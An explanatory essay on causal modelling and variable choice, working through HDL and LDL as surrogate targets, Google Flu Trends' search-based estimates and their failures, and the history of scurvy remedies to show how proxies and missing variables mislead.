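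The paradox can also occur when the surrogate is a real cause and the drug works only through it. Suppose a drug improves the surrogate in 90% of patients, lowering their risk by 1 percentage point, and worsens it in the other 10%, raising their risk by 20 points. The surrogate improves on average, and a better value would lower anyone's risk, but average risk rises by 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points.

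Prentice's test also has a practical drawback because it requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers can use one drug's results to justify the surrogate for the next drug, but the next drug may have effects that the first lacked.

LDL has a better record as a surrogate than HDL, partly because researchers have changed it in so many ways. Ray told Campbell that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. Regulators therefore approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL by more than half, in July 2026, before anyone knew its effect on heart attacks. Yet torcetrapib also lowered LDL, and more patients died. A surrogate can show a drug's effect through only one path, so European regulators had good reason to require the final PREVAIL results even after approving obicetrapib.

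### A good predictor can be a poor target

HDL can still help predict heart attacks. American doctors can estimate a patient's risk with the PREVENT equations (2023), which include HDL. If HDL is only a proxy for metabolic health, it can add information that the other measurements miss. In the invented example, a doctor who knows nothing else about an untreated patient should put the risk at 6.6% if HDL is high and 11.4% if it is low.

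Those numbers stop being correct once patients take a drug that raises HDL. A patient whose HDL has more than doubled on obicetrapib doesn't have the metabolic health of someone who reached the same level without it. HDL may still be informative among treated patients. In the obicetrapib trials, the HDL levels patients reached were associated with their rate of cardiovascular events, according to *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a set of slides on the pooled analysis. But the model now needs to include the drug because it is another cause of the proxy, as leaf disease was in the farmer's model.

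Even a variable that causes a disease may not be a good target for treatment. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL whose level depends mainly on genes. Genetic studies support Lp(a), but not HDL, as a cause of heart disease. The first large trial of a drug aimed at Lp(a), pelacarsen, was presented in November 2026. The drug lowered Lp(a) by 78% in more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease, but did not change how soon they had major events, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

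Ray still considers Lp(a) a cause, but is less sure that lowering it will prevent events in patients like these, who already had heart disease and were often receiving other treatments. Lp(a) might matter more while plaque is forming, or treatment might have to last longer. A gene acts over a lifetime, and a drug started at 60 does not undo the previous six decades. If Ray is right, the useful target is Lp(a) at a particular age or stage of disease, which a graph with a single "Lp(a)" variable cannot represent. The trial's researchers still recommend measuring Lp(a) to estimate risk.

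Pelacarsen's failure also casts some doubt on NewAmsterdam's explanation of obicetrapib's apparent benefit. The company calculated that reductions in LDL and Lp(a) together accounted for 84.5% of it, mostly through LDL but with an important contribution from Lp(a). This kind of calculation is open to confounding, because a trial randomises who gets the drug but not how far each patient's Lp(a) falls. In the only large trial to target Lp(a) directly, pelacarsen reduced it much more than obicetrapib did, and this made no difference.

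### Total cholesterol has no single effect

Doctors once paid most attention to total cholesterol, which is roughly LDL plus HDL. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 40, for a total of 170. One diet raises LDL by 20 and another raises HDL by 20, so both bring the total to 190. The first increases the patient's risk by about 14%, according to Ray's rule. The second probably has little or no effect, judging by the trials. We therefore can't say how do(total = 190) affects the risk without specifying how the total changes.

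*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this problem with total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) shows when a coarse variable can safely replace finer ones. A forum post explaining the 2017 paper, *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, describes researchers who survey diet studies and find that higher cholesterol sometimes increases heart disease and sometimes reduces it. The results become consistent when the researchers treat LDL and HDL as separate variables. The example assumes that HDL is protective, but it works equally well if HDL has no effect, because the two diets still lead to different risks.

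The formal condition compares two ways of getting to the same answer. Let τ be the function that turns a detailed description into a coarse one, here by adding LDL and HDL together. Let ω translate each detailed intervention into a coarse one, so that both diets become do(total = 190). The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

```
τ applied to P_detailed(· | do(i)) = P_coarse(· | do(ω(i)))
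```

On the left side of the equation, someone intervenes on LDL and HDL, lets the effects occur, and then adds the two levels together. On the right side, they intervene directly on total cholesterol. The two diets give different distributions of heart attacks on the left side, but they are the same intervention on the right side and can have only one distribution there. The equation must therefore fail for at least one of the diets.

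Every coarse intervention must also correspond to something a person could do in the detailed model. And if one detailed intervention extends another, by fixing the same variables at the same values and fixing additional variables too, its translation must extend the other's translation in the same way.

Whether a variable passes depends on the goal and on the permitted interventions. Total cholesterol would be a good variable for studying another disease if that disease depended only on the total. It would also work for heart disease if every available treatment changed LDL and left HDL alone. A variable needs no more detail once the remaining differences don't affect the goal. For example, a given amount of LDL can correspond to countless arrangements of atoms, but a doctor can ignore the differences between them if they all lead to the same risk. This partly answers how finely to measure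 a variable, which the ancestor criterion leaves open.

By this standard, HDL cholesterol is itself a doubtful variable. *Rare variant in scavenger receptor BI raises HDL cholesterol and increases risk of coronary heart disease* (Zanoni et al., 2016) describes people with a faulty version of the receptor through which the liver takes cholesterol from HDL. Their HDL cholesterol is high because the liver removes less of it, and they have more heart disease than other people. Someone else's could be high because the HDL particles are collecting more cholesterol from the arteries. The blood test cannot distinguish these cases, so do(HDL = 70) may be as ambiguous as do(total = 190).

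LDL is a safer variable by the same standard, because several ways of lowering it have had similar effects, though a new method could still be an exception. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* also acknowledges a regress, because a coarse model is trustworthy if it matches a finer one, but the finer one needs support too. In practice, modellers stop at variables whose effects have stayed consistent across experiments.

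### Goals and facts in the choice of variables

The philosopher James Woodward argues that once a researcher has chosen a goal and made it specific enough, the facts about the system determine which variables serve it. He therefore does not think causation is partly a matter of taste, even if the right variables depend on the goal. By goals, he means broad aims such as prediction or causal explanation, not a researcher's preference for certain variables.

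So a doctor who wants to predict heart attacks and a company that wants to prevent them can disagree about whether to include HDL in a model, even if they agree on the facts about HDL. The doctor claims that HDL improves predictions, which can be tested on new patients. Better predictions would not be evidence for the company's claim that raising HDL prevents heart attacks, and the trials counted against that claim.

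For causal explanation, Woodward prefers variables that people can change independently of one another and whose effects are stable across circumstances. Nobody can change total cholesterol while holding LDL and HDL fixed, so a graph should not treat all three as separate causes. Its relationship with heart disease also varies with the mixture of LDL and HDL.

Some philosophers may object that preferring variables people can measure and change makes the choice depend too much on human abilities. Woodward replies that scientists do choose variables this way, and reasonably so, because they can learn about causes by manipulating and measuring such variables. These abilities often have physical explanations too. For instance, the physics of gases explains why the pressure of a gas stays stable long enough for a person to measure and adjust it.

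## Estimating influenza from web searches

In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Each week the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, the percentage of visits to doctors that were for flu-like illness, but collecting the doctors' reports takes one or two weeks. Google could produce an estimate in about a day. Nobody hoped to prevent flu by changing what people searched for, so the searches only had to predict flu, like HDL in a doctor's risk estimate. The predictions still failed because the relationship between flu and searching changed.

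### Choosing search terms by correlation

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe how Google chose the searches. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches and, without using prior knowledge about flu, measured how closely each search's share of all searches followed the CDC's figures in nine regions of the country. They ranked the searches by average score and found that adding up the top 45 gave the best estimates. The final model used only that total. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the 128 weeks used to fit it, and 0.97 in 42 later weeks.

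The top 45 searches all seemed to be about illness, but 19 of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. Accuracy fell steeply when the researchers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations". Searches about basketball and the Oscars rise and fall with flu because all three come in winter.

With 50 million candidate searches, some will match the flu by luck. Suppose each search peaked in a random week of each year. The chance that it peaked within a week of the flu in all four winters used for fitting would be (3/52)⁴, or about 1 in 90,000, so about 550 searches would match this closely by chance. Google's test was stricter because it compared whole curves in nine regions, but the regions share the same winters and many of the same habits, so they were not nine independent tests.

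Ginsberg and colleagues deliberately left irrelevant searches among the candidates. If the best candidates had been unrelated to flu, they would have known the method was unsound. The 42 later weeks were also a fair test of whether the model would work in another ordinary winter. Neither check could show what would happen if flu came in a different season or people began searching differently. The researchers warned that panic among healthy people might inflate the estimates in a pandemic.

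### Two failures in opposite directions

The first serious error was an underestimate. A new strain of H1N1 flu, known as swine flu, spread across the United States in spring 2009, but Google's estimates barely changed. Google revised the model that September, using data from the first months of the pandemic. The revised model later overestimated flu levels.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured both errors. For each outbreak, they added up how far the weekly percentage of visits for flu-like illness rose above its expected level without an epidemic:

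| Outbreak | Official total | Google's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Spring 2009, revised model (fitted afterwards) | 10.3 | 9.7 | 0.94 |
| Autumn 2009, revised model | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13, revised model | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |

In the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

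Correlation did not reveal either error, because an estimate that is always a tenth of the true value still correlates with it perfectly. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures in spring 2009 and 90% in 2012–13. The correlation also depends on which weeks one counts. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, left out the two weeks of heaviest news coverage in 2009 and found a correlation of only 0.29 for the original model during the first wave.

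*Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) says Google cared more about when a flu season started and peaked than about its size. But the model did badly on timing too. By Olson and colleagues' measure, it put the national start of the 2012–13 season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) compared Google's estimates with a method that simply repeats the previous week's CDC figure. Google's typical error was 2.2 times as large as that method's between 2009 and 2015, and 4.5 times as large in the 2012–13 season. Even three-week-old CDC figures were more accurate than Google's estimates.

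### How worry can look like illness

A small invented example shows how a model like this goes wrong. Suppose 2% of people have flu. In a given week, 30% of the ill and 1% of the healthy search for something about flu. The share of people searching is

```
0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0158, or 1.58%
```

A model fitted to these conditions works backward from the share searching, s, to the share who are ill:

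```
ill = (s − 0.01) / (0.30 − 0.01)
```

This gives the correct answer, 2%. Suppose a worrying news story then raises the share of healthy people who search to 2%, while the amount of flu stays the same. The overall share searching rises to 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.56%, and the model's estimate of how many people are ill rises to 5.4%. Healthy people outnumber the ill by 49 to 1, so a small change in the share of them who search has a large effect on the estimate. Even before the news story, they made 62% of the searches.

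The same model can miss an outbreak. Suppose the share of people with flu doubles to 4%, but the strain is new and has different symptoms, so only 15% of those who are ill use the searches in the model. Then 1.56% of people search, and the model's estimate of how many are ill falls slightly, to 1.9%.

The farmer could rely on wilted leaves because the error rates were known and stayed the same. Here the error rates are 30% and 1%, and a fixed model cannot detect a change in either.

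### Three explanations for the errors

One explanation is that the original model was partly detecting winter, and findings by Cook and colleagues give this some support. Searches about flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms made up 48% of the original model's search volume. In the 2009 pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia were too low. Both illnesses have other causes that are common in winter, so these searches may never have depended on flu as much as they seemed to. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people search differently when they fall ill in summer, or that the new strain led to fewer searches about complications.

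Google blamed its 2012–13 overestimate on news coverage. Copeland and colleagues report that the system already removed sudden jumps in searching, because jumps caused by news stories usually last three to seven days. That winter the extra searching lasted all season, so the system did not remove it. Refitting the same model to data up to 2012 lowered the estimate for the worst week only from 10.56% to 8.21%. Using a model with a separate weight for each search lowered it to 5.82%, which suggests that a few searches caused much of the error.

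News coverage is a less convincing explanation for two years of overestimates. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) attributes them at least partly to Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. If the changes contributed to those errors, Google was altering the data its flu model relied on while trying to improve its search engine.

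Outsiders could not settle the question because Google kept the list of searches secret. Google had a reason for this, since more people immediately began typing one of the searches after a newspaper printed it in 2008. But the secrecy also made the model harder to repair, because each explanation requires a different fix. Data from an out-of-season outbreak can show that a search follows winter rather than flu. If news coverage affects searches, a modeller can measure it and include it in the model, as the farmer could include leaf disease. Redesigning the search engine changes how flu leads to searching, so the modeller has to estimate that relationship again.

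### Refitting the model every week

Official figures arrive late, but a modeller can still use them to correct the error rates. Suppose the CDC reports that 2% of people were ill last week, when 2.56% searched. If 30% of the ill still search, the search rate among the healthy must have risen to 2%. This week 2.84% of people search. The old model would give an estimate of 6.3% ill, while the corrected one gives the right answer, 3%. The correction works only if worry has not changed again since last week.

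Yang and colleagues built a model called ARGO on this principle. It estimates the current level of flu, yₜ, from the official figures for the past 52 weeks and the volumes of 100 searches, Xᵢ,ₜ:

```
yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢ Xᵢ,ₜ + error
```

Every week ARGO chooses new weights using only the previous two years of data. That is 104 weeks of data for 152 weights, too few to determine them all, so the method penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. On average it used 14 of the 100 searches. Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on past data, giving it only what would have been available at the time. The table shows each method's typical error compared with repeating last week's official figure, which scores 1:

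| Method | 2009–2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Last three official figures | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Last three official figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Adding Google's estimates to past official figures slightly improved predictions over the whole period but made them worse in 2012–13. When used alone, Google's estimates were much worse than the official figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) found a larger benefit. In a model that was constantly refitted, adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used.

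ARGO adjusts only after it has made an error. In 2009 it underestimated the first jump, then gave the searches more weight the following week. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends. It also needs the official figures to keep coming, so it can supplement the CDC's network of doctors but can't replace it.

Including the pandemic in the data also helped with choosing searches. When Yang and colleagues looked for the searches that best matched flu up to March 2009, the list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When they added data up to May 2010, most of the searches on the list were about flu. Flu had spread outside winter during the pandemic, so searches that only followed the season no longer matched it.

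Google discontinued Flu Trends in 2015, but other researchers continued to use searches. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* (2019) applied ARGO in eight Latin American countries. *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty* (2023) found that searches still improved forecasts over four flu seasons. Several studies reviewed in *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction* (2024) combined searches with weather data. The underlying problem is that search data don't show whether the person searching is ill. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues addressed this more directly in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* (2021) by linking people's behaviour online to their behaviour offline. In the invented example, this would mean measuring the 30% and the 1% separately instead of inferring them from totals.

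### Predicting which searches will mislead

Refitting corrects the weight a model gives a search only after that search has caused errors. It would be better to identify unreliable searches in advance, but past correlation helps little. *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression* (Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues, 2019) describes models based on searches such as "flu contagious" that matched three flu seasons well, then severely overestimated the peaks of the next two.

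*Deceptiveness of internet data* (2017) introduced a measure called deceptiveness to quantify the risk of getting the right answer for the wrong reasons. It is the share of an estimate that comes from noise instead of flu. To test whether knowing the deceptiveness of each search would improve flu estimates, Priedhorsky and colleagues simulated searches by mixing the real flu figures with random and systematic noise. The systematic noise included bursts of media interest, slow drifts and yearly cycles. Some of it began only after the period used to fit the models, so no analysis of the earlier data could have revealed it. Models that gave less weight to the more deceptive searches made smaller errors.

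Nobody can observe how misleading a real search is, so the researchers used another proxy. They measured how far each search topic was from "Influenza" in Wikipedia's category system and gave less weight to distant topics. This worked reasonably well and would help exclude searches about basketball. But a search such as "flu contagious" can be about flu and still be misleading.

### Which proxies to keep when conditions change

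Changes like these are examples of distribution shift, meaning that the data arise differently when someone uses a model from how they arose when the model was fitted. A causal graph can help to identify which proxies will remain useful. Suppose the goal is to predict visits to doctors for flu, and the modeller can't observe infections or public worry:

```
New strain → Infections → Doctor visits → Public worry ← News coverage
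Infections → Virus in sewage
Public worry → Searches for flu news
Infections → Searches for flu symptoms ← Public worry
```

*Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) studies graphs of this kind, in which all the direct causes and effects of the goal are hidden. It measures how much a model depends on a change by how much information the change adds about the goal beyond what the model's proxies provide. Zero would mean that the model works equally well before and after the change.

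Virus in sewage is a good proxy by this standard because it reflects infections, which cause doctor visits. Infected people shed the virus whether or not they are worried. Searches for flu news are a bad proxy because worry is a collider between doctor visits and news coverage. If a model relies on these searches, its errors will vary with how much the news covers flu. Searches for symptoms are ambiguous, since they reflect both infections and worry.

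The ancestor criterion does not make this distinction. Searches for flu news correlate with infections, which are an ancestor of doctor visits, so the criterion would allow them as an easily measured proxy. A modeller who expects conditions to change should prefer proxies that reflect the goal's causes over those that reflect its effects.

Even a good proxy can have an unstable relationship with the goal. Suppose infections are high in 10% of weeks, and doctor visits surge in 80% of those weeks and 10% of the others. A sewage test is positive in 90% of high weeks and 10% of the others. A new strain then makes infections high in half of all weeks:

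| What the modeller observes | Chance of a surge, before | Chance of a surge, after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 45% |
| Positive sewage test | 45% | 73% |
| Negative sewage test | 11% | 17% |

Infections are now more common, so a positive test means something different. The test still reduces the old model's average error, though a modeller who rejected every proxy with an unstable relationship would reject it. Without the test, the old model is wrong by 28 percentage points every week. With it, the model is wrong by 28 points after a positive test and 6 after a negative one, and each result now occurs half the time, so the average error is 17 points. In a simplified setting, Mazaheri and colleagues prove that the remaining dependence on the change is proportional to the chance that no proxy reveals the hidden cause. If one proxy reveals the cause 70% of the time, that chance is 30%,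 and adding a second proxy just like it reduces the chance to 9%.

(Sewage has problems of its own. Heavy rain dilutes it, some of the virus may come from livestock, and a new strain could change how much virus each patient sheds. These problems have little to do with the news, however, so sewage and searches are unlikely to go wrong together for the same reason.)

Causal information splitting is a way to use the ambiguous proxies. In the flu example, the modeller would train two models to predict the virus level in sewage from symptom searches, one using only weeks with many doctor visits and the other using only weeks with few. Among weeks with the same number of visits, worry is unrelated to infections, so only the part of the searches that reflects infections can help predict the virus level. The final model uses these predictions instead of the searches. The method is guaranteed to do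 no harm only if the influences of infections and worry on the searches can be cleanly separated, which Mazaheri and colleagues call their strongest assumption.

They tested the method on US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fitted the models to data from 2019 and tested them on data from 2021, after the pandemic had changed how people commuted and who stayed enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Education was the stable proxy, and a model using it alone was right 69.2% of the time on average across nine states. A model that also used commuting time and Medicaid status directly was right 68.8% of the time. Filtering those two variables through education raised the average to 69.8%, but in four of the nine states the model using all three variables unfiltered did better. The unfiltered model was also the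 most accurate on data from 2019, so a modeller who expects no change has good reason to keep even the unstable proxies.

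## Scurvy and the missing variable

Researchers had measured HDL cholesterol for decades and wrongly took it for a cause. Scurvy posed the opposite problem. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to keep small blood vessels intact. Without it, people's gums bleed, and they grow weak and eventually die. Nobody knew that vitamin C existed until the twentieth century, so no rule for choosing among known variables could have selected it before then.

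Doctors knew of rough proxies for vitamin C. Chick (1953), in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, quotes Bachstrom, who in 1734 blamed scurvy entirely on going without fresh vegetables. He was nearly right, but people ran into trouble when they tried to work out which property of fresh food prevented scurvy.

### Lind's trial and the navy's lemons

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as possible. He gave them all the same basic diet and each pair a different treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid (elixir of vitriol), vinegar, sea water, a herbal paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the pair who ate it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest.

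Lind tracked the remedy and the symptoms, and held diet and lodging fixed. This makes sense on a graph where remedy, diet and lodging all affect recovery, and it requires no theory of why a remedy works. But the trial could find a cure only among the remedies tested. Hughes (1975), in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, points out that if Lind had chosen six remedies from a popular handbook of the time, such as nettle juice, cress and sweetened orange, everyone would almost certainly have recovered. The trial would then have shown no difference between the remedies.

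Historians disagree about the popular account, in which Lind proved the cure and the navy foolishly ignored it for 42 years. Lloyd (1963) blamed medical authorities for clinging to old prejudices. Others are more forgiving. The James Lind Library notes that the navy's medical board was inundated with suggestions about scurvy, and that Lind's book was one of a great many on the subject. Brian Vale concluded in a 2008 article, summarised in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, that admirals at sea mattered more than Lind and that a shortage of juice caused some of the delay. Sutton (2003) found no sign that even the Salisbury's captain, who had seen the trial succeed, later argued for citrus rations.

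Lind also advised preserving the juice by heating it for hours until it became a syrup, which hardly worked against scurvy. Hughes followed the recipe and found that half the vitamin C was lost during preparation and 87% was gone after 28 days. Anyone who tested the syrup at sea therefore had good reason to doubt that the fruit worked.

Historians disagree about how well Lind understood scurvy. Chick credits him with recognising a dietary deficiency, but Hughes thinks he probably did not see the disease as mainly a nutritional problem. Lind's other recommendations support Hughes, since they included bottled gooseberries and spruce beer, which had no measurable vitamin C after a few weeks' storage.

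The navy began issuing a regular daily ration of one ounce of lemon juice in 1795, though BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* dates this to 1790. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810.

### Acidity as the active property

Lemon juice is bulky and spoils, so the navy wanted a substitute that would keep. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800), the naval physician Thomas Trotter reported that citric acid crystals cured scurvy as well as the freshest fruit, even while patients kept eating salt meat. A surgeon on another ship found that patients taking the crystals returned to duty, while patients with milder scurvy who took ordinary lemon juice remained ill.

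Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so something else must explain these recoveries, perhaps impurities in the crystals or fresh food that nobody recorded. The surgeon had also compared the crystals with stored juice, which may have lost much of its strength. A third group that received neither would have made the comparison more informative.

The acid theory and the truth correspond to different graphs:

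```
Acid theory:   Fruit, storage, heating → Acidity → Recovery

Truth:         Fruit, storage, heating → Acidity
               Fruit, storage, heating → Vitamin C → Recovery
```

In the first graph, acidity d-separates the fruit from recovery. Once a doctor knows how acidic a juice is, knowing which fruit it came from, how old it is or whether somebody boiled it doesn't help predict recovery, which would justify tracking acidity alone.

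Lind's trial had already supplied evidence against the idea that acidity cures scurvy. In the passage reprinted as *Excerpt from James Lind* (2023), Lind reports that neither vinegar nor elixir of vitriol, both acidic, helped the main symptoms, and that a marine had developed scurvy after three weeks on the elixir. A better test would have given similar patients equally acidic drinks from different sources.

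For one Arctic expedition in 1850, the Admiralty boiled half the lemon juice and added 10% brandy to the other half, to see which worked better. Both treatments reduce vitamin C, according to *The health of nine Royal Naval Arctic crews, 1848 to 1854* (Millar, Bowman and colleagues, 2016). Without fresh juice for comparison, the experiment could not show that both were harmful.

Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. People already called lemon juice "lime juice", so the ration could change without its name changing. An order to issue lime juice was therefore as ambiguous as an instruction to raise total cholesterol.

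*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), on which Chick worked, compared the two fruits in animals. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. Combining this with the measurements by Hughes and by Millar and colleagues gives rough figures for what a sailor would have received:

| Daily amount | Vitamin C |
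|---|---|
| 1 oz fresh lemon juice | 12 mg |
| The same, after three minutes at 90°C | 6 mg |
| 1 oz fresh lime juice | 3 mg |
| 1 oz preserved lime juice | too little to measure |
| Lind's syrup made from 1 oz orange juice, after 28 days | under 2 mg |
| A quart of cider, as in Lind's trial | 4 mg |

About 10 mg of vitamin C a day prevents scurvy in people who do little physical work. The recommended amount is 40 to 45 mg, so even fresh lemon juice provided barely more than people needed.

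The type of fruit mattered, but so did boiling and storage, which complicates the usual story that lemons worked and limes did not. The 1918 study contrasted HMS Investigator, which carried lemon juice in 1850 and stayed largely free of scurvy for two years, with ships that carried lime juice in 1875 and suffered badly from it within one year. Millar and colleagues examined the medical records of the Investigator and other lemon-juice ships from the same period and found 68 cases of scurvy, four of them fatal, and the surgeons had left many others out. One surgeon took huge doses of lemon juice for his own scurvy and got no better.

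### The Nares expedition and tainted meat

In 1875 George Nares led the ships Alert and Discovery towards the North Pole with a supply of lime juice. The following April, parties left the ships to haul sledges across the ice. Scurvy appeared in three of the parties after about 10, 17 and 27 days. The expedition had 60 cases, 58 of them among the sledge parties.

Hansard's *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee* records a parliamentary debate in which speakers blamed the scurvy on stale air below deck, exhausting work, unfamiliar food, and Nares's decision not to supply the sledges with lime juice. Each of these would have its own arrow into scurvy on a graph. Hansard reports that an Admiralty committee identified the missing juice as the cause. According to Freeze Frame, Nares rejected this conclusion, and diaries show that the men did take some juice on the sledges.

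The timing fits poorly with the committee's explanation. According to the 1918 study, symptoms take four to eight months to develop on a poor diet. The men must therefore have been short of vitamin C before they left the ships, when they were still drinking lime juice every day. Nares had doubled the ration shortly before they set out, and he knew that earlier sledge parties had gone without juice and stayed healthy. These facts pointed to a problem with the juice itself, which the committee could have investigated by comparing it with juice from fresh lemons.

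As doctors lost confidence in lime juice, some began to suspect that tainted meat caused scurvy. An expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–97 seemed to confirm this. A party that ate a lot of fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed well, while the crew on the ship ate canned and salted meat, took lime juice daily and got scurvy. Two graphs fit this result equally well:

```
Poison:      Canning and salting → Poison in the meat → Scurvy
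Deficiency:  Canning and salting → Something lost from the meat → Scurvy
```

To tell whether scurvy came from poisonous canned meat or from something missing in the diet, someone could have kept the meat and added fresh vegetables. If the meat was the cause, the vegetables should not have helped.

As people became better at sterilising cow's milk in the late nineteenth century, more bottle-fed infants developed scurvy. The tainted-food theory predicted the opposite, but the planners of Antarctic expeditions in 1901 and 1910 still relied on it when choosing provisions.

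In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs nothing but grain, and the animals developed a disease very like scurvy. Adding fresh cabbage or fruit juice to the grain prevented or cured it. Drying the vegetables or cooking them for a long time weakened the effect. The choice of guinea pigs was lucky, because most species make their own vitamin C and would not have become ill. Holst and Frølich could test the effects of food and its preparation one at a time without knowing what the protective substance was. Chemists identified it as vitamin C in the 1930s.

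### Why a missing variable has no probability

A modeller who is unsure which of several known graphs is correct can average their predictions:

```
P(Y | do(a), data) = Σᵢ P(Y | do(a), Gᵢ, data) × P(Gᵢ | data)
```

The probabilities of the graphs on the list always add up to 1, so if the true graph isn't among them, evidence against one false graph raises the probability of another.

Suppose a doctor in 1880 gives the acid theory a probability of 0.7 and the tainted-food theory 0.3. Lime juice then fails to prevent an outbreak. The doctor thinks the chance of this is 5% if the acid theory is true and 50% if the tainted-food theory is true. The doctor correctly updates the probability of the tainted-food theory to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or 81%, even though the theory is false.

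The doctor could reserve some probability for "a cause nobody has thought of", which would be a sensible way to admit doubt. But without knowing what the cause is, the doctor can't calculate how probable it would make the outbreak or say which food would prevent the next one.

### Learning new variables from an expert

People can learn about a missing variable from someone else. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a barley farmer whose crop is deformed despite good seed and fertiliser. A neighbour explains that a fungus spread in the heat and that fungicide would have prevented it. The farmer has to add both a variable and an action to the model.

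Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, give a method for doing this. A program starts with an incomplete influence diagram and makes the same kind of decision again and again, while an expert who knows the full diagram watches. The program can't observe variables or take actions that it doesn't know about. It learns of new ones in four ways:

- If the program has recently been doing badly enough, the expert suggests a better action, which may be new to it.
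- If the expert recommends opposite actions in two situations that look identical to the program, it asks what the difference was.
- If the known variables can't account for the rewards it has received, it asks what else affects them.
- If it can't find anything that a variable affects, it asks what that variable does.

Suppose an expert had told the navy to rely on juice for one voyage and on fresh potatoes for another. A program that recorded only whether each ship carried "lime juice" would have identical records for the two voyages. It would then prompt the expert to name a difference between them, and the expert might answer that the ships carried juice from different fruit.

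The program assumes that every variable the expert mentions is an ancestor of something that affects its reward, so the expert in effect applies the ancestor criterion for it.

The program's old records contain no values for a newly discovered variable, so the program discards those records but keeps its conclusions as a starting point. If it had given a 60% probability to one set of variables being the parents of crop yield, it might now give about 54% to that set and 6% to the same set plus the new variable. Discovering a new action is easier, because the program has never taken that action and can fill in the old records to show this.

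Innes and Lascarides prove that the program's average loss eventually falls to the level the expert tolerates, however little information it starts with, as long as it considers every possible set of parents. They tested the method on random problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables, running each experiment 100 times. In each run, the program began with one action and one outcome and made 5,000 decisions. It learned to choose optimally, and did so faster than a version that discarded everything it had learned whenever it discovered a new variable. When the expert was more tolerant of mistakes, the program learned more slowly and reached a worse policy, because the expert never mentioned the last few useful actions.

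The method depends on an expert who knows all the relevant variables and never makes a mistake. Nares had no such adviser. The navy's top medical official had recommended lime juice for sledge parties, which meant carrying more of the same ineffective juice.

### Why beliefs may never become correct

Without an expert, a decision-maker has to learn from surprises. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models someone who holds beliefs about several causal models, chooses the best action according to those beliefs and observes the result. The person then rules out any model that could not have produced the result and updates the probabilities of the rest in the usual way. If no model is left, the person switches to a set of backup beliefs.

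The first example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and the number of snakes rises. The governor's model cannot explain this, so he adopts a new model that includes breeding, then cancels the bounty.

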